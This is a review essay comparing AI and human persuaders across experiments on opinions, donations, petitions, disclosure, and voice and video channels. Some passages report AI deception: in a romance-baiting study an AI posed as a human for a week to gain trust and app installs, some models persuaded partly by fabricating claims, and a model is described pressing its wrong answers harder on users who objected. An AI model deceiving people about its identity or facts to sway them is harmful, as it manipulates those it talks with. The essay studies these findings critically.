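In this experiment, the AI used fewer words like "completely" than the human persuaders did, and it remained more persuasive after adjustment for such words. These results did not support Liu and colleagues' suspicion that AI persuades better because it sounds certain.

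### Claims that needn't be true

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with a persuader's success. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Fabrication therefore can't explain all of the AI's success, but some of that success probably wouldn't count as persuasion in Fogg's sense. Finding out how much would take an experiment that restricted the AI to claims it could support.

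### What this means for Fogg's list

These results support one of Fogg's six advantages, the ability to handle large volumes of data, but his list leaves out the ability to deliver many facts quickly. The slow AI, which had lost that ability, could still bring up the right fact at the right moment, but it only tied with the coached debaters.

Knowing more facts may still give an AI an advantage over people who haven't prepared. The slow AI shifted opinions by about 10 points, twice as much as the random laypeople and more than the canvassers' 6.9, although these groups took part in different experiments. The debaters had spent about sixteen paid hours researching the topics before they faced the slow AI, which closed much of the knowledge gap.

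The experiments barely test the other advantages on Fogg's list. Everybody typed, so they don't test modalities. Each persuader had only one conversation, which rules out most of what Fogg meant by persistence and ubiquity. Human and AI persuaders were equally anonymous strangers. Persistence within a conversation doesn't explain the AI's lead either, because the slow AI kept people talking for almost exactly as many turns as the fast one. Scale affected only the logistics. Persuadees assigned to a human were less likely to get a conversation because a human had to be free.

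### Donations and petitions

Persuadees give up nothing by moving a slider, and Fogg had advised researchers to measure behaviour instead of attitudes. In the fourth experiment, persuadees received a £1 bonus and chose how much of it to give to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

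Compared with a control chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus, or about 7 pence per person, and the AI raised them by 21.3 points. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. In relative terms, this gap is larger than any of those on political opinions, even though the canvassers had worked for the firm that once raised money for the cause. This experiment didn't include a slow version of the AI, so it can't show whether throughput was again the reason.

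There are grounds for doubting that it was. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the contests with debaters and canvassers, describe two experiments in which AI models tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. There were no human persuaders. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A conversation with the AI raised the share who did so by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. (Signing is a yes-or-no matter, so these points, unlike those for opinions, are shares of people.)

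The versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on support and on signing was 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. Of those eight, telling the AI to provide information about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Letting the AI choose how to mix the strategies increased signatures the most, by 23.7 points. How much people felt they had learned strongly predicted changes in their attitudes but did not predict whether they signed.

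These correlations rest on few data points. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.05 across fifteen points is compatible with anything from about −0.5 to 0.5, and one of 0.18 across eight points with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes a relationship harder to detect. The evidence therefore counts against assuming a strong link between the two effects but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

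Prior support for the petition helps explain the difference. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not already supported it, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Someone who agrees but hasn't signed needs a push rather than the reasons that someone who disagrees may need. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the distinction in politics between persuading voters and mobilising supporters.

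The donation study provides weak evidence in the same direction. Listeners rated the AI above the canvassers on every technique the researchers asked about. The gaps were largest for helping listeners plan how they would act and for building from small commitments to larger ones, and smaller for information. The ratings may partly reflect general goodwill, since people who have just given money to a good cause might think well of whoever asked.

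These experiments bear on Fogg's claim by showing that machines have beaten professionals both at changing people's opinions and at getting them to act. The reasons may differ, however, so making a chatbot more informative might change more opinions without raising any more money.

### Five to ten months later

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes a follow-up from September 2026, when all participants were invited back. In the three experiments on political opinions, 2,782 persuadees rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations.

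Among the conversations that the researchers could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead was down to 1.5 points, though still statistically significant. In the donation study, participants received another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and those who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser did not give detectably more than the control group.

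Petty and Cacioppo's model makes the opinion results slightly surprising, because it predicts that attitudes fade faster when people haven't weighed the arguments carefully. An AI that sends 300 words in under a second might overwhelm people's ability to do so, in which case its effects should have faded faster than those of slower human messages. Instead, about 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5 per cent of the human persuaders' effect, but both figures are so uncertain that the AI's effects may not be more durable.

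The decay matters more for some uses than others. A fundraiser needs the money only once, and a campaign can time its conversations for the week before an election. But a health service that wants people to keep exercising would gain little from a single conversation whose effect falls from 13 points to 2, so it would have to rely on repeated conversations.

### A week of messages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that compared a machine with people over several days. The study concerned romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend or court someone online before drawing them into fake investments. The experiment tested whether an AI could win as much trust as a human operator.

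The researchers told 22 participants that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI posing as a person. The conversations were platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for asking for money. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers explained it to everyone afterwards.

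Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner on standard questionnaires, especially on emotional trust, but the difference on reliability wasn't statistically significant. They sent the AI between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages, and one described it as "almost addictive". Forty-six per cent installed the app that the AI recommended, while 18 per cent installed the one that the human partner recommended.

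With 22 participants, those percentages amount to about ten people and four. The two requests also differed: the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. Every participant had both partners at once, so the more attentive one may have taken time away from the other. The results are suggestive about trust but weak evidence about compliance.

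The human partners were people from a university with six hours of training, who did the chatting as part of their regular work, though the August press report *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) calls them scammers. Gressel and colleagues point out that real operators would probably do better, because they have months of experience and, in many cases, captors who force them to succeed.

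Even so, the experiment provides evidence about persistence that single conversations can't. The AI was attentive every day for a week, and participants singled out how interested it seemed in everything they told it. A person with other work to do would find that hard to match. But the AI also lied about what it was, so its success was not persuasion under Fogg's definition, and nobody knows how much trust it would have earned if it had admitted to being a machine.

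### Paid listeners, strangers and keyboards

In all these experiments, the people being persuaded had volunteered and were paid to take part, and most had to stay for at least a couple of exchanges. An AI that approaches people who haven't signed up must first get them to answer, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that this will limit its persuasiveness more than the choice of technique will.

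The human persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, so none of these experiments shows how an AI would compare with a friend or a trusted doctor.

The chat window may have hindered the human persuaders more than the AI. The experiments with debaters and canvassers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. Both rules make sense in a controlled experiment, but a campaigner who texts voters for a living can paste in a prepared paragraph of facts, and the human persuaders fell short on throughput. Letting them use prepared text would be a simple way to test how much of the AI's lead comes from producing text faster.

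Switching from text to speech would change the contest even more. The coached debaters typed about 32 words a minute, while people in ordinary conversation speak about 150. An AI can't usefully talk much faster than that, because the listener has to follow it. If machines win in text mainly because they produce words faster, their advantage should shrink when both sides talk, unless a voice gives the machine some new advantage.

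## Experiments on anonymity and on arguing with a machine

In the contests with debaters and canvassers, nobody told the listeners whether they were typing to a person or a program. This makes the comparison of skill fair, but it removes any advantage a machine gains when people know it is a machine, including the one Fogg attributes to anonymity.

Fogg used "anonymity" to mean that the user feels unobserved, not that the persuader hides its identity, as the operator of fake accounts does. His 1998 paper gives the example of HIV Roulette, an exhibit at a San Francisco museum where visitors made hypothetical choices about sex and saw how these would affect their chances of catching HIV. Visitors could try out choices that they would not want to describe to a nurse.

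### What people tell computers

By the 1990s many researchers had tested whether people admit more to a computer than to a person, with conflicting results. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that compared computer questionnaires with face-to-face interviews or paper forms. Most of the questions were about sensitive topics such as drug use, mental health or a criminal record. On average, people disclosed more to the computer, by 0.33 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39). The results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and the average fell to 0.21 when six outliers were removed.

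People disclosed more to a computer than in an interview by 0.62 standard deviations, but more than on a paper form by only 0.20. A typical person at a computer would therefore disclose more than about 73 per cent of people in an interview and 58 per cent of people filling in a paper form. The 0.62 figure is the relevant one for Fogg's argument, since he was comparing computers with people. The computer's real advantage over paper is that it can reply, but much of its lead over interviews probably comes from removing the interviewer, which paper does just as well.

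Other results suggest that people were trying to avoid being judged. The effect was larger for sensitive questions than for others (0.35 against 0.16). It was also larger among medical and psychiatric patients, who may have more to fear from what others decide about them. People alone at the computer showed a somewhat larger effect than people with company, though that difference could be due to chance.

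The effect also shrank over time, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to 0.44 in those from 1987 to 1991, and it was lower again in those from 1992 to 1994. The public may have been learning what could happen to an answer typed into a computer, but the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew more about computers than other adults did. Weisband and Kiesler also cite a study in which computer scientists disclosed even more than other people. Changes in program design may also explain the decline. Early programs often didn't let people go back and change an answer, so some of the early disclosure may have been answers that people regretted but couldn't delete.

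In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had an animated character on a screen conduct health-screening interviews. They led some participants to believe that the character was automated and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing and less concern about the impression they made. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. So even when a machine has a face, believing that nobody is controlling it can make people more open. But the face itself may reduce disclosure. In an experiment that Weisband and Kiesler describe, people revealed less to a computer counsellor with a talking face than to one that used only text.

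### From disclosing to being persuaded

Someone who tells a program how much he drinks has given it information that may help it find an argument that suits him, but he hasn't agreed to drink less. A persuader who got the same information from a database would have the same advantage, so the advantage comes from the data, and anonymity is a way of collecting it.

Disclosure might also make people easier to persuade by making them like the listener more. According to *Self-disclosure and liking* (1994), a meta-analysis of research on relationships, people come to like others because they have disclosed to them. If the same happens with machines, a personal question could make someone more receptive even if the program ignored the answer.

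Moon's *Intimate Exchanges* (2000) provides some evidence for this. Her first experiment found that people's willingness to reveal intimate information to a computer depended on whether the computer offered information about itself and on the order of the questions. Her second found that intimate exchanges could affect how consumers behaved in later interactions. That goes further than the questionnaire studies, which measured only what people disclosed. However, people may have been responding to what the computer told them rather than to what they had told it.

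An experimenter could separate the effects of liking and profiling by randomising whether a program asks personal questions before it makes its case, and whether it can use the answers in its argument. If disclosure works through liking, the questions should increase agreement even when the program can't use the answers. If it works only through profiling, they should help only when it can. The distinction matters because a program's owner can copy a user's answers and give them to any number of other persuaders, but can't easily transfer the user's affection for the program.

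### Feeling private and being private

People who feel unobserved at a computer can be wrong. Weisband and Kiesler mentioned the impression that answers "disappear" into the computer, and they worried that a false sense of privacy had given the world "an easy, cheap way to obtain sensitive information from people". They noted that courts could use electronic forms as evidence and that many organisations claimed a right to monitor whatever passed through their networks. They also reported that six assistants at William Morris lost their jobs after candid emails about their bosses went to an administrator by mistake.

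Conversations with a chatbot may be even less private if the company stores them under the user's account. A teenager who asks a chatbot about drugs while logged in under his own name avoids an embarrassing conversation, but he leaves a written record of his questions, most of which an adult might have forgotten within a month.

In the experiment with the animated interviewer, people's beliefs about the character were enough to change how openly they spoke. A false sense of privacy may therefore help a persuader as much as real privacy would, at least until the user finds out. But if the operator encourages the false belief, the result no longer counts as persuasion in Fogg's sense. An operator who provides real anonymity gives up some of the information needed for personalisation.

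### Favours, flattery and teamwork

Another line of research seems to conflict with the evidence on disclosure. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford argued that computers are social actors, meaning that people automatically apply social rules to them despite knowing that computers have no feelings. Nass and Moon describe politeness and reciprocity towards computers as overlearned behaviours, habits so well practised that people follow them without thinking. But if people responded to computers exactly as they do to people, they would be as guarded with a computer as with an interviewer. The disclosure results suggest that the social response is at best partial.

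Fogg and Nass tested reciprocity with 76 people. A computer appeared to search the web for each participant and returned either very useful or mediocre information. Participants could then help a computer by comparing as many colours on its screen as they liked, supposedly so that it could create a palette suited to human vision. Half of the participants moved to another, identical computer for this task.

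Participants who had received useful information completed an average of 11.0 comparisons if they stayed at the same computer and 5.9 if they moved to another. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task, 104 seconds compared with 60. However, participants who had received poor help made more mistakes if they stayed at the same computer, which Fogg and Nass interpret as retaliation. A program that tries to earn a favour but gives bad help may therefore do worse than one that offers no help.

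Fogg and Nass had also tested flattery, in an experiment they called *Silicon Sycophants*. People praised by a computer felt better and thought more highly of it, even when they knew the praise was unrelated to how well they had done. Fogg and Nass classed this as a change in attitude and wrote that no earlier research of this kind had clearly changed behaviour. The later magazine profile of Fogg, which reported that flattered people were willing to do more work, may have mixed up the two experiments.

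Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, tested whether a computer could change someone's mind about a question, which neither of the earlier experiments did. Each of 56 students ranked twelve items, including a flashlight, a pistol and two quarts of vodka, by their importance for survival in the desert, then discussed them with a computer. The computer gave every student the same information. Its ranking systematically rearranged the student's own, so it disagreed with everyone to the same extent.

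The researchers told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count. Those who expected a shared evaluation moved their final rankings closer to the computer's, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations, judging from the published test statistic. Calling the student and the computer the "blue team" made no difference. Nass and colleagues conclude that the students treated the computer as a teammate, but the students may also have taken its advice more seriously because their own evaluation depended on it. The paper describes the effects as the same as those of a human teammate, but it bases that comparison on earlier studies, because the experiment had no human teammates.

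These experiments suggest that some techniques people use to persuade also work when computers use them, but not that they work better. Even the basic social response to computers may not have lasted. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated a 1994 experiment on politeness in which a computer taught people facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. In the original study, people rated the computer more favourably when they entered their ratings on it than when they used an identical computer in another room (5.6 against 4.5 on an index of positive ratings), apparently out of politeness.

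The original comparison had about ten people in each group. Heyselaar tested 132 participants at a Dutch university and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. By a rough calculation, her result is compatible with a politeness effect of up to about 0.3 standard deviations, while the original effect was around 1.5.

Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to machines only while the machines are new. If so, today's chatbots could lose whatever they gain from flattery and favours as people get used to them. She also mentions that participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and so been polite to both. The scores fit this explanation slightly better, since both groups gave ratings close to those of the polite group in 1994. But the two sets of students lived in different countries and nearly thirty years apart, so the match may be a coincidence. Her experiment tested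 only politeness, on a plain desktop computer that never called itself "I", so it doesn't show whether the results on reciprocity and flattery would hold up today.

### Why people don't argue with a machine

More recent experiments suggest that a machine can gain from people *not* treating it as a person. Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026) describes a series of studies he ran with Jung. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI chatbot, and others to another participant. This belief was the only difference between the groups, because a large language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to persuade each participant of the opposite of their initial view.

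Participants who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more and argued less. They explicitly disagreed less often, used fewer negations and words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

Tomaino attributes this to people's beliefs about AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many said that it couldn't genuinely hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded. People enjoy arguing partly because they might change the other person's mind, so there seems little point in arguing with something that can't change. But arguing also protects a person's existing opinion, because every rebuttal requires another reason for it, and people who don't argue lose that protection.

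Three variations support this explanation. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, the participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had an explicit goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants read a one-way message. This last result is the most informative, because the AI label should have helped there too if people simply trusted machines more.

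The other two are less conclusive. Someone who sets out to win an argument may also read the other side's points more critically, and an AI that can be talked out of its view may seem less sure of its facts. A more direct test would assign some people to write rebuttals and others not to, whatever they believed about their partner. Tomaino's account gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Few people feel strongly about when to exercise, but they might argue with anything, including a machine, about abortion or immigration.

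People argue less with a machine because they have nobody to convince. Fogg doesn't list this advantage, but it resembles anonymity, which lets people speak more freely to a machine because nobody is there to judge them. Both effects depend on what people believe about machines, and those beliefs may change.

AI can sometimes be persuaded. *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (2026) reports that language models shift from their initial answers under persuasive prompting, and shift further over several turns. But Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study of 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model defended them. Users who meet this resistance have some reason to stop arguing, even though the model's answer may still be wrong.

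If a chatbot designed to persuade concedes a point, the user may concede one in return. But the concession also shows the user that the chatbot can change its position, which made people argue more in Tomaino's experiments.

### When people distrust the label

Other studies have found that people resist a persuader more when they know it is an AI. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that language models often swayed debate participants or the audience, more noticeably in spoken debates when participants didn't know an AI was involved. People who knew or suspected it were more critical of the model's arguments. However, those who only suspected it may have done so because the arguments sounded odd, so their suspicion may not have been what made them critical.

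Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports research from the University of Michigan in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. People who dislike a chatbot may still accept its arguments, but they would probably end the conversation sooner if they were free to leave.

Conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories whether or not they recognised it as an AI, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.

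Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, who found that people were more open to hearing about opposing policy positions when they thought the message came from an AI. Reluctance to argue can't easily explain this, because the participants were responding to a message rather than holding a conversation. Tormala's explanation is that people believe AI doesn't intend to persuade, has no inherent bias and can draw on a great deal of information. But being open to a view is only a step towards adopting it, so this result doesn't contradict Tomaino's finding that the AI label made one-way messages no more persuasive.

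The disagreement with Huang and Wang's meta-analysis is harder to explain. Huang and Wang found that machines influenced behaviour more than people did only when communication went one way, whereas Tomaino found that the AI label helped only when people could reply. One possible reason is that the meta-analysis compared real machines with real people, and many of the older machines were poor at conversation, while Tomaino's participants all talked to the same capable model. Tomaino also studied opinions rather than behaviour.

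People may distrust a chatbot less when it converses well. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar of the "negative machine heuristic", people's tendency to assume that machines lack human intuition and judgement. The more conversational a chatbot was, the less its users relied on this assumption, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Evidence of distrust from studies of stilted chatbots may therefore not apply to current ones.

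The belief that AI has no intent to persuade is a more serious problem, because it is false whenever somebody has instructed the AI to persuade. In Friestad and Wright's terms, people who hold this belief have no reason to use what they know about persuaders' tactics. Labeling the speaker as an AI could then make them less wary, unless the label also includes what the AI is trying to get them to do.

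## Experiments on text, voice, video and embodied agents

In most experiments so far, people typed. Fogg thought computers had an advantage because they can also speak, play video, draw graphs and run simulations. But a canvasser on a doorstep already has a face, a voice and a body, so if richer channels persuade better, they may help human persuaders at least as much as machines. The machine's advantages over people would be showing things no person can, and choosing or changing the channel at will.

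"Many modalities" therefore covers three claims: that richer channels persuade more than plain ones, that matching the channel to the person helps, and that switching channels along the way helps. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim.

### Political videos and their transcripts

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans in total. The first used 48 political advertisements on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned participants to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the visuals, or see nothing.

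Video made people more likely to believe that the events had happened, for example that Senator Bernie Sanders had called for free public college. This effect was 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second. The effect on agreement with the message was much smaller, at 0.08 and 0.11. If agreement on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, video would add 2 or 3 points.

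That is small in absolute terms, but so was the effect of the text. Compared with seeing nothing, reading a transcript moved attitudes by only 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations, so the effect of video was roughly double that of text for the advertisements and about 80 per cent larger for the COVID-19 clips. With effects this small, the ratios are very uncertain. A campaign choosing between an advertisement and its transcript should use the advertisement, but campaigns don't usually send out transcripts. Wittenberg and colleagues note that a proper article might persuade better than a transcript, which would reduce video's advantage.

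Video's advantage was similar across the 72 messages. This is mild evidence against the idea that video persuades by distracting people from the argument, since distraction should help weak arguments and hurt strong ones. The evidence isn't stronger because professionally made advertisements may not differ much in the quality of their arguments.

Participants in a survey look at whatever the researchers show them, whereas people scrolling through a newsfeed can skip most of it. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News in *Is watching believing?* that video might catch the attention of people who would ignore text. Video could then change more minds in total, even if it persuades each viewer only slightly better. Wittenberg later studied this possibility in her dissertation, according to MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*.

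Health research comparing video with text has produced mixed results. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* reports a Dutch trial of an obesity-prevention programme. Compared with a control group, both the video and text groups consumed less energy, but only the video group had a lower body mass index. Neither version made people more active. The researchers concluded that video did better, though a significant effect in one group and not in the other doesn't by itself show that the two groups differed. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a systematic review, cites earlier findings that video had smaller effects than text or video games. One suggested reason is that readers have to imagine the scene, while viewers can take it in with little effort.

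### Giving a chatbot a voice and a face

A text chatbot can answer questions, which a political advertisement can't, but it lacks the advertisement's vividness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that interactivity helps, with two AI models 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a static message. It is less clear how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes when it also has a voice and a face.

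Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups in *Whale You Go Green?*, the largest direct comparison in this section. Four groups each spoke with a different animated character: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. The fifth used a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Everyone did a simulated shopping task before and afterwards. For each of four products, they chose between two equally priced versions, one with less packaging.

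The comparison between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot is the most useful, because the two had similar instructions and the same facts. Out of four products, people who spoke with the woman chose on average 0.40 more with low packaging than people who typed to the chatbot (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67). On a seven-point measure of environmental attitudes, the difference in her favour was only 0.11 and could have been due to chance. None of the conversations detectably changed how much people were willing to donate to a climate cause.

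The woman had a face and a synthetic voice, and participants spoke to her instead of typing, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. People also speak faster than they type, so those who spoke may have had more conversation in the same few minutes. Credibility doesn't seem to explain the result, since participants rated the woman and the text chatbot equally credible on average, at 4.69 out of 7.

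The avatar was also up against a very weak persuader, since the text chatbot had no effect on shopping choices compared with no conversation. The researchers had told all the characters to mention refills once and otherwise to give figures only when asked. The AI that beat the debaters, by contrast, made about 37 factual claims per conversation. A face might add much less to a chatbot that uses so many facts.

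Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, found no clear advantage for a face or a voice over text. Their 92 participants spent about seven minutes with an AI that played an older version of themselves through text, voice or an avatar with their own aged face. A control group talked to a neutral voice chatbot. All three versions made people feel more connected to their future selves than the control did, with no significant differences between the three.

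Albrecht and colleagues conclude that the form matters less than the quality of the conversation, but their experiment was too small to establish this. In the shopping experiment, the avatar's lead was roughly 0.4 standard deviations after adjusting for people's starting scores. With about 23 people in each group, their experiment would detect a difference of that size only about a quarter of the time. Feeling connected to one's future self may well affect decisions about saving, but it is also not the same as changing one's mind.

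In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), an AI persuaded people more than control conversations did, both in text and in audio. But the audio group had only 24 people, was separate from the text group, and could read a transcript while talking, so the result shows only that an AI can persuade through speech. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites a four-week randomised trial in which using a chatbot by voice rather than text made no significant difference to loneliness or socialising. Loneliness and socialising aren't measures of persuasion, but the trial is a reason not to assume that a more human voice has a more powerful effect on people's lives.

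### An AI on the telephone

The political scientist Ethan Busby and colleagues tested speech on a much larger scale, in an experiment that Dolan (2026) describes in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*. They recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025 and measured their views on government spending on national defence and aid to the poor. An AI then phoned them to argue about one of these subjects.

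The calls lasted two or three minutes, according to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век. The system transcribed what the person said, passed it to OpenAI's GPT-4o and read out the reply in one of 14 synthetic voices. It asked people for their opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. Participants knew beforehand they would be talking to an AI, although the caller didn't repeat this during the call. On average, their answers moved towards the AI's side, but Век doesn't report by how much.

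Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. The AI had the same instructions whichever voice it used, which makes this comparison more informative than one between a man and a woman canvassing in person, who may differ in word choice as well as pitch. Even trained actors struggle to keep such habits constant. Dolan also reports that people changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor, and that women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men.

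The equal averages may hide a difference. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's own summary, reports that female voices were less persuasive for positions that conflict with gender stereotypes, and that male voices showed no such drop. The reported drop was small and came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs another test before anyone relies on it.

The experiment compared one voice with another, so it can't show whether the AI would have done better by typing. A short call leaves less room for the many facts that helped the AI beat the debaters.

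### Social presence and good listening

A face and a voice are thought to persuade partly by creating social presence. Skalski and Tamborini tested this with 125 people and an on-screen character that delivered a message about blood pressure. The character was either interactive or not, and either attractive or unattractive. The results were consistent with a causal chain in which interactivity increased social presence, presence made people process the message more, and processing changed their attitudes and intentions. An unattractive character did no harm, though the researchers had expected it to.

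However, the experiment randomised only the beginning of the chain. People who already found the message convincing may have paid more attention to it and felt closer to the character, so presence may be a result of persuasion as well as a cause. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers showed a recorded message on small, medium and large television screens and compared it with a printed version. The results fitted the idea that a more vivid picture increases presence, but the researchers acknowledge that the change in presence may have come mainly from the difference between print and television rather than from screen size.

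An experiment with human persuaders gives reason to doubt the last link. In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro and colleagues (2025) had professional canvassers talk by video for about ten minutes with each of 1,485 people in the United States about unauthorised immigration. They independently randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment to the participant's opinions.

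The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made participants like the canvasser more and think harder about the conversation, but it didn't make the story any more persuasive. This is consistent with Petty and Cacioppo's model, in which thinking harder about an argument makes it more persuasive only if the argument is strong.

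Everyone in this experiment was on video, so it doesn't show whether video persuades better than text. But attentive listening, one of the main things that a face and a voice make possible, did not detectably increase persuasion. This slightly favors machines, because IJsselsteijn and colleagues counted sensitivity to another person's mood among the strengths of human persuaders. However, the participants had agreed to a ten-minute conversation. Listening well might help more on a doorstep, where it could keep people from leaving before the persuader finishes the story.

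### Whales, aged faces and robots

Fogg's argument is strongest where a computer can present something that no human persuader could, such as the beluga whale that described the changes in its Arctic home in the first person. The whale was the only character that clearly improved environmental attitudes compared with no conversation. It also outperformed the unnamed woman by 0.31 points on the seven-point attitude scale. Of the 97 people who spoke with the whale, 22 mentioned affected animals or ecosystems in their feedback, compared with one person in all the other groups combined.

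Half of the participants returned about two months later, some of them having had another session with the same character. Those assigned to the whale still chose 0.66 more low-packaging products, out of four, than those who had had no conversation. The whale's lead over the average of the other three characters was not statistically significant. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn also gave the whale a different kind of script, so the story may have mattered more than the animation. A text chatbot that told the same story in the whale's name would have helped to separate the effects of story and animation.

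Virtual reality can go further by letting people experience a consequence before it happens. Albrecht and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a realistic, aged version of themselves in virtual reality became more willing to wait for a larger sum of money. They also cite research in which bank customers who saw aged avatars of themselves were 16 per cent more likely to contribute to a retirement account. A financial adviser, by contrast, can only ask a client to imagine being 70. Still, the text version of the older self in *Future You* did about as well as the avatar, so some of the benefit may come from thinking about old age rather than from seeing an aged face.

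Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an immersive study in which an embodied agent increased people's sense of presence but didn't reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks. The reviews they cite found no consistent advantage for embodied agents across tasks.

None of these experiments used a physical robot. A robot in the same room as the person it is trying to persuade may create some of the social pressure that makes a human visitor hard to refuse, so results for avatars may not apply to robots. The fairest test would have the same robot deliver the same script in the room and on a screen, because comparing a robot with an ordinary chatbot would change the voice, the face and the novelty of the encounter as well as physical presence.

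### Matching the channel to the person

Matching people to channels can help only if different people respond best to different channels. If video is 2 points better than text for everybody, a persuader should send everybody the video and doesn't need to know anything about them. But if video is 4 points better for half of the audience and 4 points worse for the other half, the average difference is zero, but matching still gains an average of 2 points per person over sending everyone the same thing.

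The available evidence looks more like the first case. Wittenberg and colleagues found that video's advantage did not differ consistently by age, party, political knowledge or how reflectively people think. In the Dutch obesity trial, researchers had expected video to work better for people with less education but found no significant difference by education. They cite a similar trial on smoking with the same result.

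These studies sorted people by broad traits, not by which channel they prefer. Text may work poorly on someone who never reads anything long, whatever their age or education. Ben Tappin, another of the researchers on the video study, told MIT News that some audiences may simply prefer watching to reading. An experimenter could ask people which channel they prefer, then randomly give half of them the other one. If matching matters, those who got their preferred channel should change their minds more. The experimenter should also record how many people in each group finished the message.

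Within a channel, a persuader can also choose a voice to suit the listener or the message. Research at the University of Cincinnati, described in *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (2026), suggests that voices similar to the listener's own are more persuasive. And if female voices really are less persuasive for certain political positions, the owner of a calling system could avoid that disadvantage by using a male voice for those positions, whereas a human canvasser has only one voice.

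People may also use different channels for different purposes. In *Future You*, 52.6 per cent of the text conversation concerned careers, while voice and avatar conversations turned more often to the meaning of life. A persuader might therefore prefer text for getting someone to plan and speech for getting them to reflect, but the experiment didn't test whether either choice would change behaviour.

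### Switching channels

Perhaps the most natural reading of Fogg's claim about many modalities is that a program can combine them, for example by texting someone in the morning, phoning at lunchtime and showing a graph when the conversation turns to money. The effect of combining them remains largely untested. In the experiments with chatbots and avatars, each person used only one channel. Wittenberg and colleagues' participants could see one message as video and the next as text, but never the same message in both forms.

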